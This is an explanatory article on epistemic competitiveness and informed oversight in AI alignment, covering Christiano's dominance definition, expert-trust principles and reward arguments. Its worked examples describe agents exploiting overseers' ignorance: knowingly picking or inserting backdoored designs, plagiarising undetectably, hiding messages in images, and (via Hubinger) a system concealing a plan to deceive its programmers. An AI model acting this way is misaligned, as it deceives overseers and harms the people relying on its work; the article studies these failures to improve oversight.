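# Epistemic competitiveness in AI alignment: who must keep up with whom in knowledge and judgement

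## What must keep up with what

In AI alignment, epistemic competitiveness means being at least as good as another reasoner at knowing, inferring and judging what matters to a decision. Alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what the people they serve intend. According to several arguments, safety depends on how well the parties keep up with each other. People can correct a system only if they can assess its work, and they take a serious risk when they leave decisions to a system that judges worse than they do. The phrase has no settled definition, and most researchers who study the comparison use other names for it.

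Suppose a company has an AI review its software designs before engineers build them. The engineers know the payments system far better than the AI does. They sat through last winter's outages, and they remember that one large customer sends all its invoices on the last night of the month, a fact nobody wrote down. The AI has never seen that traffic, so it wrongly recommends a smaller queue. The AI has the advantage with the encryption code. Everyone has the same source files, but the AI works out that two requests arriving in a certain order would reuse a secret key, which no engineer had noticed.

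The queue mistake comes from information the AI has not observed, and an engineer can correct it in one sentence. The encryption gap comes from differences in inference, meaning what a reasoner concludes from its observations. Giving the engineers the files would not close it, because they already have them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, wrote about this kind of gap in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He said it is natural to explain "better-informed" by facts about the world, but he was interested in the different inferences that agents draw from the same data.

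Now the company asks whether to scrap the whole system for a new design meant to last ten years. No test can settle that before the money is spent, and even afterwards nobody will see how the rejected design would have fared. Judgement is what a reasoner concludes when feedback is poor or never comes. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly distinguishes work that is easy to check from work that is not. Coding agents are strong partly because it is easy to find out what works, and forecasts are also easy to score. It is much harder to say what makes a conceptual clarification clarifying and not merely satisfying. Poor judgement can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. The engineers will find out about the queue at the end of the month, but bad advice about the next ten years may look sensible for most of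 that decade.

Whether the AI "knows more" than the engineers therefore depends on the subject. It is ahead on encryption and behind on payments, and neither side can easily find out which of them is ahead on the ten-year question.

### Overseers, agents and rewards

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2018) frames the alignment problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" An agent here is an AI system that takes actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, called the reward, for its actions, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded kinds of action more likely. The overseer decides what reward each action receives, and may be one person, a team, or people helped by other AIs.

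Economists study a human version of this arrangement, in which a principal, such as a client or shareholder, relies on an agent to act on the principal's behalf. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* identifies the same difficulty in both cases, which is getting an agent to try to do what someone else wants. Economists call their measure of what failure costs the principal "agency rents".

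The company's engineers could train the reviewing AI by scoring its reviews. They know enough about payments to judge whether a review is right, but they might end up scoring encryption reviews on how well they are written. Even an AI that isn't hostile could recommend a library with a flaw the engineers cannot see. The review would still earn a high score, and training would strengthen whatever produced it.

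One reason to use AIs as helpers is that people cannot score every action of a system that acts all day. The scheme of Leike and colleagues already gives most of the scoring to a machine. Users' feedback trains a second model, called a reward model, which supplies the agent's rewards. The other reason is that some proposals are too difficult for people to judge. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them. An assistant that explains the argument or looks for errors in it might let people avoid this choice, provided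 the assistant is capable enough at physics.

### Competitive with whom

Alignment researchers use "competitive" for several comparisons, and it helps to ask each time which party is in danger of falling behind.

When an overseer scores an agent, the overseer must keep up with the agent. Rewards steer the reviewing AI towards good designs only as far as the engineers can tell good designs from bad ones. The most demanding form of this requirement is informed oversight, under which the overseer must know everything the agent knows about how good an action is.

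When people rely on an AI, the AI is the one that may fall short. An AI that understands payments less well than a company's engineers can still save them time, so long as they read each review and make up their own minds. If the AI's approval alone is enough to ship a design, the company is practising deference, which means letting another party's judgement settle a decision without an independent check. Nobody is then checking for mistakes the AI makes because it doesn't know about the month-end invoices. A commenter on Josh Clymer's essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) drew this distinction, writing that some acceleration of research does not require AIs that are fully competitive with humans, whereas deference does. The same commenter guessed that AIs that could handle week-long machine-learning tasks but had no interesting ideas might speed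 up safety work five to ten times. Another participant doubted the figure, since it would hold only if such tasks made up more than 90% of the work.

An aligned system can also be compared with rival systems whose builders did not try to align them. A safe system protects few people if everyone prefers a dangerous one that works better or costs less. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) splits this comparison in two, following a 2021 essay by Hubinger. Implementation competitiveness concerns how hard the system is to obtain. A proposal fails this test if it needs significantly more resources, such as computing power or data, than the alternatives. Performance competitiveness concerns whether the system would be powerful enough to compete with other AI systems if the developers got exactly the model they wanted.

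Their own proposal shows how a system's price and its power can diverge. They wanted developers to use large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, only to predict what capable humans would write, never what another AI would write. In January 2023 this looked fairly cheap to implement, because developers were already spending the vast majority of their training compute on prediction, though they cautioned that this might not hold if a new paradigm displaced that way of building models. The proposal was weaker on performance, because a model confined to predicting people can do only what people could do. They thought the limit was any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. An unrestricted rival would outperform the model beyond that limit. Those estimates apply to the models of early 2023, but the distinction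 between price and power does not depend on them.

Performance of this kind doesn't guarantee good judgement either. A model that predicts excellent human experts might advise its owner as well as any expert the owner could hire and still lose to a stronger rival. It seems at least as likely that a system could beat its rivals at writing code, where results are easy to measure, and give bad advice on strategy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes this possibility seriously in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). It expects AI companies to have their own reasons to advance some abilities, and lists messy conceptual work and sound reasoning among those that might be bottlenecks for safety work. The essay also applies "competitive" to both speed and quality. Human labour may become "uncompetitive" because it is too slow beside the AIs, while the AIs' judgement should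 be as good as that of the best people, or "competitive with top human experts".

### One system on both sides

These comparisons all apply together once the company, unable to check the encryption reviews, buys a second AI to score the first. The second AI oversees the reviewing AI, and the engineers rely on it, so it must keep up with both. If it can't follow the reasoning about the secret key, it may approve a library with a flaw that the reviewing AI knows about. It will also reward the recommendation of a smaller queue unless it learns about the month-end invoices. It can ask the engineers about the invoices, if it realises it should, but for the encryption code it must do the reasoning itself or get the reviewing AI to lay the reasoning out in a form it can check. For the ten-year design, it needs judgement that the engineers have reason to trust, even though they can't test it quickly.

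The checker also has to be worth the delay and expense it adds. If it delays every release by a month, the company will be tempted to switch it off, and a competitor may never have installed one. Adding a third AI to check the checker may catch more errors, but it costs more and leaves the engineers with the same question about the third AI.

Measures that help with one comparison can hurt with another. A less capable reviewing AI is easier to keep up with, which is partly why Redwood Research would hand decisions only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability the work requires. But Redwood also argues that as AIs improve, avoiding deference to them on a growing number of decisions becomes less competitive and less feasible. On that view, pressure from rivals largely determines when the AIs' judgement has to be good enough. This is a forecast about incentives, which Redwood's essay does not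 measure.

### Where the idea came from

Christiano posed the overseer's side of the problem first. The reference entry *Informed oversight*, last updated on 24 March 2016, already cites two of his posts, one on adequate oversight and one on the informed oversight problem. Taylor et al. (2016) made informed oversight one of eight research topics for the field. They asked how to train a reinforcement learning system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer, such as a human, assess its performance accurately. As they word it, the agent is partly responsible for making its own work easy to judge.

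By 2019 Christiano was asking more broadly whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but remains beyond human understanding. To help overseers, two of the best-known proposals rely on people's ability to reason in large teams or to judge arguments between AIs. *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation, using a relation called epistemic dominance. Roughly, the system dominates a computation if an observer who hears the beliefs of both always adopts the system's. Christiano regarded the definition as preliminary, and chose the awkward name "ascription universality" partly to save better words for the better definitions he hoped would follow.

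Other papers raise related concerns under different names. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that earlier theoretical work on whether an AI would let people shut it down assumed that humans know everything the AI does. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds a similar assumption in political theory. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, assess its record and take the power back. Rost calls the rough parity this requires between governors and governed "cognitive comparability", and argues that a vastly more capable AI could understand the people governing it far better than they understand it. The argument rests on a reading of existing theories and on a hypothetical superintelligence. It makes a good case that the theories depend on parity, but leaves open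 when, or whether, parity will fail. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* uses the plainer term "AI epistemics" for the calibration, honesty and sound reasoning of AIs that advise decision-makers. This standard applies only to the adviser, so an AI could improve by it and still know less than the person it advises.

More recent writing on deference sets standards for AIs by comparing them with human experts. Clymer proposes training AIs until they can improve their beliefs as well as the best humans can and report their findings as faithfully as top human experts do. He hopes that people can recognise good research habits even where they cannot check the conclusions. In a February 2026 essay, Redwood Research proposes that AIs taking over most AI safety work should match the judgement of top human experts in that field. Redwood calls this a reasonable target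 but admits that nobody really knows what level would suffice.

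## What it means for one reasoner to know more than another

A reasoner who knows more than another can still be further from the truth on some questions. Suppose a die under a cup has landed on five. Someone who knows only that the die is fair puts the chance of a number above three at one half. A second person hears from an honest witness that the number is odd, which leaves one, three and five, so she puts the chance at one third. The number is above three, so the better-informed person's estimate is less accurate. Her estimate of the chance that the number is exactly five has improved, from one sixth to one third. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano rejects defining "knowing more" as being closer to the truth on every question, because just learning a true fact will almost certainly make a reasoner less accurate on some claims.

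The second person still deserves more trust, and anyone who knew about the witness could have said so before lifting the cup. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, calls a reasoner epistemically efficient relative to you if it makes no error that you can predict. It may often be wrong, as long as you can't predict the direction of its errors. Share prices, for example, are often wrong, but an ordinary investor can't tell which shares are too cheap today. If you know that an AI's estimates of delivery times are always a week too short, the AI is not efficient relative to you on delivery times, and you can correct its estimates by adding a week.

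You can judge a reasoner efficient without following its reasoning. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky discusses someone who expects the chess champion Garry Kasparov to beat an amateur. This person predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won, a prediction that could turn out to be false.

Efficiency compares a reasoner with you, but Christiano wanted to compare a question-answering system, A, with any other computation, C, including one that answers no questions or answers them dishonestly. To compare their beliefs, he first needed a way to say what a computation believes.

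### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Christiano calls this step ascription. He ascribes beliefs to A by asking A questions and treating the answers as A's beliefs. If A replies that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), then A believes that there probably are. This procedure would give wrong results for a person who speaks only Spanish, or one who lies. Christiano accepts it for A because he wants to use A's answers, and knowledge that doesn't affect those answers would not help him.

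Christiano is far more generous in attributing beliefs to C. One method is to give C questions in some encoding and ask what beliefs would explain its answers. Another is to treat C as pursuing a goal. If we assume a chess program is trying to win, we may be able to infer from its move that it believes a certain line is lost for White. A third is to examine what C's output depends on. If a program prints 1 for a particular number, and would have printed 0 had that number not been prime, then in some sense the program knows that the number is prime. Christiano doubts that anyone can make this method precise, because it involves imagining that a mathematical truth is false. Parts of a program can also have their own beliefs. For example, a routine that arranges data in memory may have beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

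These methods can disagree about the same program. A chess engine's moves imply different beliefs depending on whether it is trying to win or to play like a person. Christiano requires A to match every set of beliefs that some reasonable procedure would ascribe to C.

Christiano acknowledges that "reasonable" is the least precise word in the definition. As a guide, he says that the procedure for ascribing knowledge must not do the difficult reasoning itself. For example, a procedure could factor a huge number and then ascribe knowledge of the factors to a thermostat. The procedure did all the mathematics, so A does not have to match the thermostat's supposed knowledge.

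### The dominance equation

With beliefs ascribed to both sides, Christiano compares them from the standpoint of a third party, an observer. A's beliefs dominate C's, from her standpoint, if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

X is whatever the observer wants to estimate. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so an estimate of X is a probability. "Bounded" means X cannot be arbitrarily large. E stands for the observer's best estimates, E₁ for A's and E₂ for C's, and each amounts to an infinite table with one number for every quantity. The vertical bar means "given that". Φ, the Greek letter phi, is a fact about the tables of A and C, such as "A puts the chance of rain near 30%". Φ is "nice" if it is simple to state and finitely many entries, known to finite precision, are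 enough to confirm it.

The left side is the observer's best estimate of X after she learns Φ. The right side is her best guess at A's estimate of X, given the same fact. Dominance requires the two to agree whatever she learns about the tables.

In the earlier example, a company's engineers cannot fully check an encryption library. One engineer, the observer, gives a 1% chance that the library contains a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker. C estimates 90%. A has examined C's reasons. C reacted to a routine that skips a security check, because such routines usually meant a backdoor in the code C learned from. A traces the routine, finds that it seems to run only during testing, and estimates 2%. The engineer now learns that A's estimate is about 2% and C's is about 90%, so the right side of the equation is about 2%. If A dominates C from her standpoint, the left side must be about 2%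 as well, so she adopts that estimate rather than staying at 1% or averaging A's and C's estimates to get 46%.

The equation also constrains her before she hears A's answer. If Φ is a fact that holds whatever the tables contain, then her present 1% must equal the average of the answers she expects from A. For example, she might think A equally likely to say 2% or something close to zero. If she were sure that A would say at least 2%, she should already be at 2% or higher.

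Suppose instead that she hears C's 90% and nothing from A. Her estimate may rise a good deal if she expects that A, having looked into the matter, would also give a higher figure. Once she has A's answer, though, C's opinion should not change her estimate any further.

This is a lot to ask of A, because there may be good reasons to trust C even when nobody understands how C works. Suppose C was found by searching thousands of simple programs for the one that best picked out backdoors in old libraries. Its record is evidence that its methods work. Christiano makes the point with an image classifier found by the same kind of search, which may "believe" that a new picture contains a curve typical of dogs. A cannot ignore such beliefs just because no one has explained them. It has to work out what C's methods imply about the case at hand before it is justified in saying 2%.

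How A arrives at its table also matters. One program might calculate its estimates at length, while another prints the same estimates because somebody typed them in. The observer can reasonably trust the first and not the second, even if the typed numbers happen to be right. Dominance therefore depends on how the observer would describe each reasoner, and one program may dominate a given reasoner while another with identical outputs does not.

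Quantities that depend on A's own answers can create paradoxes. Let X be 1 if A gives X an estimate below one half, and 0 otherwise. Whatever A answers, the observer can see that the answer is wrong. Christiano requires Φ to be "nice" partly to rule out such paradoxes, but he was not sure he had found exactly the right condition.

### From one computation to all of them

No single system A could dominate every computation, since for any A there are computations with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems, written A[C], that grow with the computation C they have to match. The family is universal, from the observer's standpoint, if A[C] dominates C for every C.

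In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so one system must deal with all computations of that complexity. In the practical version, it can also use C as a hint, for example by inspecting a neural network's internal activity during training. In both versions, Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compares it to a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. When a commenter asked how much simpler C had to be, he said he wanted a result such as a system with a budget of kn steps dominating the same kind of system with a budget of n, for some constant k above 1. If k were a million, the overseer would need a million times as much computation as the system it oversaw, which few developers would pay for.

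A universal system could tell an overseer what C leaves out of its answers, and an argument about rewards in the next section relies on this. It could also identify what makes C work well and adopt it, so a safe system need not perform much worse than an unsafe one. No one has proved that any practical system is universal, and until "reasonable" is defined, it isn't clear what a proof would have to show.

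### What the observer already knows

Suppose the observer has just watched a coin land heads, while A, which was elsewhere, assigns heads a probability of 50%. The observer is certain of heads, so the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is one half. Because the equation has to hold for every quantity, A fails however much it knows about encryption. To dominate anything from the observer's standpoint, A must know everything she knows.

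This is an odd result for a definition meant to compare A with C, since C may never have heard of the coin. It is also the result that matters most for competitiveness between people and AIs, because people nearly always know something that an AI has not observed. If engineers remember the month-end invoices and an AI has never heard of them, then by this standard the AI does not dominate even the simplest calculator from the engineers' standpoint. In Christiano's example, a debate between AIs that he judges himself may be universal from his standpoint, but a debate judged by Alice cannot be unless he believes that Alice knows everything he does.

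A commenter on his post, troubled by the case of a random number that the observer has just thought up, suggested a weaker equation:

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here the observer no longer has to adopt A's estimate of X. It is enough that, once she has heard it, she can learn nothing more about X from the two tables. The coin is no longer a problem, because she is certain of heads before and after.

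Christiano replied with a counterexample to the repair, adapted here to the company. The engineer knows which of two libraries, red or blue, will ship. A knows which one has a flaw, and she thinks either is equally likely to have it. If she asks A whether the library that ships is flawed, A can only say 50%, which gives her no new information. But if she learns that A is sure the blue library is flawed, and she knows that blue is shipping, she can conclude that the shipping library is flawed. The tables held more information about X than A's estimate of X did, so the weaker equation fails as well. A could satisfy it only if A knew which library was shipping.

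The case also shows that the failure can do little harm, since the engineer gets the right answer by asking a better question and combining what A knows with what she knows. A is a good source for her even though A would be a poor substitute for her judgement, and neither equation distinguishes between these roles.

Christiano thought the dependence on the observer's knowledge was an artefact of his approach. He hoped for a better definition based directly on justified belief, but noted that philosophers had long worked on very similar problems without getting far enough for his purposes.

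### Older accounts of trusting an expert

Philosophers and statisticians were asking what it takes to trust an expert long before the question came up for AI. The philosopher Haim Gaifman gave a standard answer in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first published in 1986): you treat someone as an expert if, given that her probability for an event is t, yours is t too. So if an expert forecaster puts the probability at 30%, you do too. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues 2021) groups this principle with many others of the same form under the name Reflection, the rule of adopting certain opinions given that the expert holds them.

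Christiano's equation is closely related to Reflection. If A could hold only a finite number of different sets of opinions, some Φ would single out the set that A does hold, and the equation, like Reflection, would require the observer to adopt it. The equation also requires that nothing she then learns about C change her mind. Gaifman's principle demands less because it involves no second reasoner, but the coin is still a problem for it. The observer has seen heads, so an expert who says 50% fails the principle on that event. She could still apply the principle to the weather and exclude coins.

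David Blackwell, a statistician, took a different approach in the early 1950s by comparing experiments, meaning sources of evidence such as medical tests. One experiment is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker, whatever her prior opinions and whatever is at stake, can expect to do at least as well with the first as with the second. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when you could imitate the second experiment by adding random noise to the results of the first. For example, a scanner for software flaws is more informative than the same scanner with a tenth of its reports flipped at random, because anyone with the original scanner can randomly flip a tenth of its reports herself.

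The coin does not disqualify A here, because Blackwell compares two sources of evidence with each other, regardless of what the observer has seen or what she believed beforehand. But his ordering can't rank many pairs of sources. For example, it can't rank a person who knows payments against an AI that knows encryption, because some decisions depend on payments and others on encryption. A deeper limitation is that Blackwell assumes decision-makers draw every conclusion their evidence supports. Two reasoners with the same source files have the same evidence, so his ordering ranks them as equals even if only one of them can find the flaw, which is the difference Christiano set out to measure.

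Dorst and colleagues also judge an expert by decisions. On their account, you defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would prefer to have it made with her opinions instead of your own. They call this giving her power of attorney. They replace Reflection because experts can be modest, that is, unsure whether their opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose the best-informed person in a room is only 70% sure that her opinions are those of the best-informed person. Given that they are, you should be certain of it, but Reflection requires you to adopt her 70%. So you can satisfy Reflection only if you are sure that your expert has no such doubts. Christiano's equation leads to the same contradiction if A has such doubts and X can be a question about A's opinions.

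The best-known repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions your expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that some people qualify as experts under this principle even though nobody should trust them. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a and b, and you think they are equally likely. If a is true, your "expert" assigns only 20% probability to a, and if b is true, she assigns only 20% to b. Once she learns that she is the expert, she can work out which possibility is true, so she qualifies under New Reflection. But her actual opinions always favour the false possibility. If a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1, you break even on average by guessing, but you lose every time if she bets for you.

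Their own principle, total trust, falls between the two. You totally trust an expert if, for any quantity X and any threshold t, learning that her estimate of X is at least t would leave your own estimate at t or above. Suppose the figures in the last example were reversed, so that she assigns 90% to a when a is true and 80% to b when b is true. If you heard her assign 90% to a, you could infer that a is true, so you would move to 100% instead of matching her. You would still be glad to let her bet for you. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust holds exactly when you would let the expert make every decision on your behalf.

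The principle has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. In one of the paper's examples, you think three possibilities have chances of 17%, 56% and 27%, and a gamble pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. You expect to lose 0.26, but the expert expects to gain at least 0.3 whatever her opinions turn out to be, so she would take the gamble. The example is set up so that you follow her lead on the probability of every proposition, and even on conditional probabilities, yet you would not want her to decide for you.

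They also recover part of the accuracy test from the start of this section. You totally trust an expert about a quantity if and only if you expect her estimate of it to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The person who was told about the odd number did worse on one question, but anyone who knew of the witness would have expected her to do better. They call a measure reasonable if every reasoner expects her own estimate to score best on it. One such measure is not enough, because they found cases in which you expect the expert to do better on a popular one, the squared error of her probabilities, and still should not defer to her.

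Total trust does not require you to match the expert's probabilities, but it still fails if you saw a coin land heads and the expert gives heads a 50% chance. You would not let her bet on the coin for you, so you do not trust her on everything. Dorst and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting trust to a particular question, just as people defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

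Trust limited to one question is weaker than Reflection even when the expert has no doubts about herself. In one of their cases, she says 100% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, and is right whenever she does. Otherwise she says 60% when the true rate is one half, so you would not copy her 60%. If a ticket costs 55 and pays 100 if the event happens, on your own you would put the chance at one half, refuse the ticket and gain nothing. If she decides for you, she buys at 100% and you gain 45, buys at 60% and you lose 5 on average, and refuses at 0%, so your average gain over all the cases is 8.75. *Local Trust* makes the same point with Alice, an expert who is overconfident when she says 75%. You would not adopt her number, but you would do better to let her choose, whatever the payoffs.

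This standard is more usable for a person working with an AI. The engineer could totally trust A about flaws in code while relying on her own judgement about the payments system. Some practical questions would still require both. A can answer "Is the blue library flawed?", but "Is the library we ship flawed?" depends on her knowledge as well as A's. Total trust also compares the observer with only one expert, so unlike dominance, it does not establish that A has taken in everything useful in C.

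### Trust from whose standpoint

Whether A dominates C depends on what an observer would believe, and her judgement may be poor. Christiano grants that she may trust A where A is in fact worse informed than C. He defends the definition by its intended use. People work on AI safety because they have arguments that something will go wrong, for instance that C will design a computer with a backdoor and trick A into approving it. If A dominates C, the observer expects A to know about any backdoor that would really work, so this argument no longer gives her a reason to expect failure, though something may still go wrong.

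The defence is stronger than it sounds, because her trust in A must hold whatever she could learn about the beliefs of A and C. If some discoverable fact about C's beliefs would make her side with C against A, then A does not dominate C, even if she never learns that fact. This protects her against her ignorance of what the two systems believe but not against her ignorance of the world, and A can share her mistakes. Christiano agrees that C will sometimes get lucky when an assumption that A considers silly turns out to be right. Someone could also find a lucky computation on purpose by searching through enough of them. To prevent this, Christiano would require A to dominate the whole search, including the step that selects the computation.

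The choice of observer is harder to settle. If Google's engineers build an AI that is universal from their standpoint, they can conclude that it serves its users well, but its users may disagree. Christiano thinks this is true of any product. He is less comfortable with observers who know less than we do, but he needs them for schemes in which the people involved see only part of the evidence. Asked why anyone should trust such an observer's verdict, he imagined learning that you would expect good results from an AI if you didn't know much chemistry. He thought you should be fairly happy with that, though he allowed that the AI might cause a chemical disaster that any chemist would have foreseen. He also said that a good definition should never produce such a statement, and he expected to change the definition before anything depended on it. That seems right, because the statement offers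 very little reassurance about an AI that works on chemistry.

### Beliefs that behaviour does not settle

Another commenter objected to the first step, ascribing beliefs. He had argued before that no one can deduce what an agent wants from its behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations, and he thought the same was true of beliefs. For example, a chess program that gives up its queen may believe that the sacrifice wins, may want to lose, or may just play badly. Choosing one of these explanations requires an assumption about how rational the program is. He said that would be "prescribing beliefs", not ascribing them. He saw the Spanish speaker and the liar as two instances of this much more general problem.

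Christiano assumes no fact of the matter about what a system really believes, so A must match every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C. Silly ascriptions don't make this harder. For example, someone could say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what pleases God, but nobody has any reason to think those beliefs are accurate, so A loses nothing by ignoring them. C is hard to dominate only where it has done work that makes its beliefs accurate.

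This answers the worry about arbitrary beliefs but not the one about where to stop. Christiano gives the example of a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it. The program contains information about what the people are thinking in some form, but an interpreter would have to do much of the work of extracting it, so it is unclear whether the program knows what they are thinking. If this counts as knowledge, A must be able to do that work too; if it doesn't, C may contain knowledge that A can overlook and still meet the definition. Christiano counts it for the sake of argument and admits that the boundary is fuzzy.

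People who test AI systems face a practical version of the same difficulty. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, discusses a rule that some scientists recommend because people attribute minds too readily. Under the rule, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless the system has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. Rushing restates this in terms of probabilities: without the feature, observing the system's behaviour should not change your estimate of its ability. A tester who followed the rule could repeatedly see an AI without the feature mislead people and be no more confident that it was capable of deception. Applying universality does not require the tester to settle whether the AI can deceive, but it does require someone to judge which ascriptions are reasonable, and behaviour alone is not enough to support that judgement.

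### Persuasive errors

The dominance equation requires the observer to expect that A is right, whether or not it is, and she may expect this because A's arguments are convincing. Suppose the library does have a backdoor, and A defends its 2% with an elegant account of the test routine that contains an error no engineer at the company could find. The equation can still hold from the engineer's standpoint if she regards A as a careful reviewer.

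She has some defence if she knows how A was made. If she knows that developers selected A for its ability to win people over, she has a reason to doubt it before it speaks, and she would no longer adopt whatever it says. The defence fails if she does not know what developers selected for, or if she wrongly thinks that only sound arguments persuade her.

Christiano proposed restricting the people inside A to inputs they can handle sensibly, because he expected that a person who could receive any input, however long or strange, would eventually behave badly. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they are given rich inputs. An engineer may spot a fault when she reads a whole file but miss it in any ten lines. The restriction therefore removes some of her knowledge along with the danger, and A no longer meets the definition's requirement that it know everything the observer knows.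 This is why Christiano was interested in less-informed observers. He thought the difficulty was "probably OK", though subtle, and did not prove that any set of inputs is both narrow enough to be safe and rich enough to be universal.

### What went into the training

Even if A dominates an AI, A may miss something that happened before the AI existed. Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, describes a system that is dangerous because it works out how to deceive its programmers and hides that it has done so. A procedure that examines the system's reasoning would ascribe the hidden plan to it. Hubinger then replaces the system with a list of what it does on every possible input. Following the list produces the same deceptive actions, but the list contains no reasoning, so a procedure that looks only for reasoning would find no plan and might classify the list as safe.

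Nobody expects to deploy a list of that size. Hubinger is concerned that reasoning can happen during training and leave only its results in the trained model. This might happen through distillation, for example, in which developers train a new model to reproduce the answers of a more powerful system. Suppose the powerful system knew that a library was flawed and recommended it for that reason. The new model could learn to recommend the library without containing anything we would call knowledge of the flaw.

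In a comment on *Nuances with ascription universality*, Christiano replied that the list is easy to dominate, but that the computation C should instead be the training process that produced the list, which may be much harder to match. His own examples already had this form, with C searching for a program before running it. Hubinger and Christiano also define universality differently. Hubinger compares a system's stated beliefs with any others one might ascribe to it, which makes universality a kind of honesty, whereas Christiano compares A with every other computation of limited complexity. Christiano thought Hubinger's version was probably the better approach in the long run.

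They agree on the main point, which requires only a change in what C stands for in the definition. In practice, it could require much more. Hubinger warns that even if developers one day have tools that make every part of a finished model transparent, these might not be enough to guarantee universality unless developers could make the training process just as transparent.

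## Why an overseer is said to need everything the AI knows

Christiano's argument for informed oversight is that an overseer should know everything the agent knows about how good an action is, because otherwise she might reward flaws she can't see. His definition of dominance let him turn this argument into a short derivation.

### The argument about rewards

Let U(a) be how good an action a really is for the people the agent serves. Nobody can observe U(a) directly, so the overseer rewards the agent with her best estimate of it:

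r(a) = E₁[U(a)]

E₁ stands for the overseer's estimates, E₂ for the agent's, and E for our own. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions, a₁ and a₂, and always takes the one with the higher reward. If it takes a₁, the overseer must rate a₁ at least as highly as a₂, so her estimate of U(a₁) − U(a₂) is zero or more.

This tells us only what the overseer thinks. Now suppose her beliefs dominate the agent's from our standpoint, so that we adopt her estimates whatever we learn about the agent's. Then our estimate of the difference cannot be negative either:

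E[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = E[E₁[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ] ≥ 0

Φ includes the fact that the overseer scored a₁ at least as highly as a₂, and it may also include facts about what the agent believes. So even if we found out what the agent thinks of a₁, we would not wish it had chosen a₂.

The derivation assumes that the overseer honestly tries to estimate U. An overseer with other aims would reward the wrong actions however much she knew. It also assumes that the agent takes the action with the higher reward. Training gives us reason to expect this only in situations that resemble the training, a difficulty Christiano treats separately. The conclusion also compares only the actions available to the agent, so if every design on offer is bad, an agent with a perfectly informed overseer will pick the least bad one.

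### A backdoor in numbers

Suppose a company has to choose between two designs. Design A is worth 10 to the company if it is sound and −90 if it has a backdoor. Design B is worth 8. The overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that design A has a backdoor, so she scores it at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9, one point more than design B. The agent knows that design A has a backdoor, but it still gets a higher score by choosing that design, and the company ends up 98 points worse off than with design B.

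The overseer may have made good use of the evidence she had. If one in a hundred designs of this kind has a backdoor, 9 is the correct average for design A, and always choosing design A beats always choosing design B. An agent that knows which designs are flawed could raise the company's average to 9.98 by switching to design B whenever design A has a backdoor. But the agent has no reason to switch, because it earns a reward of 9 for design A whether or not the design is sound.

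The loss could be much larger if the agent also writes the designs. The overseer may have based her 1% on her experience with human programmers. An agent that had some use for backdoors could put one in every design and still earn 9 each time, until someone found out.

*Informed oversight* states the general condition in terms of efficiency, the idea from the previous section. If the reward is an efficient estimate of an action's value relative to the agent, then from the agent's point of view, earning the most reward is the same as doing the most good. The reward is not efficient here because the agent can predict that the overseer's score for design A is 99 points too high.

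### What a smarter overseer can miss

Christiano's plagiarism example shows why it may not be enough for the overseer to be cleverer than the agent. Suppose an agent that is supposed to write original fiction takes its plot from an obscure novel. The overseer is the better reader and critic, but she has never seen the novel and cannot search every book ever published, so the story looks original to her. An overseer whose beliefs dominated the agent's would know about the novel, because the agent does, and would mark the story down.

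The agent is easier to catch if it looks up books in an external memory, because the overseer can check which ones it consulted. There may be no such record if training has stored features of the novel in the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques for that case.

*Informed oversight* gives simpler examples. In one, the overseer wants part of a solution to a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The agent solves the whole puzzle and gives her a few rows. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions don't match the agent's rows, so she can't tell whether those rows belong to any solution. In another, she wants pictures of cats without hidden messages. She can't detect the messages, so she has to give every picture the same score.

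A comment on the entry points out that the agent can show its Sudoku rows are good by revealing the rest of the solution, but has no short way to show that a picture contains no hidden message. It could easily show that a picture does contain one. Realistic decisions tend to have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to get the agent to reveal the arguments against its own proposal.

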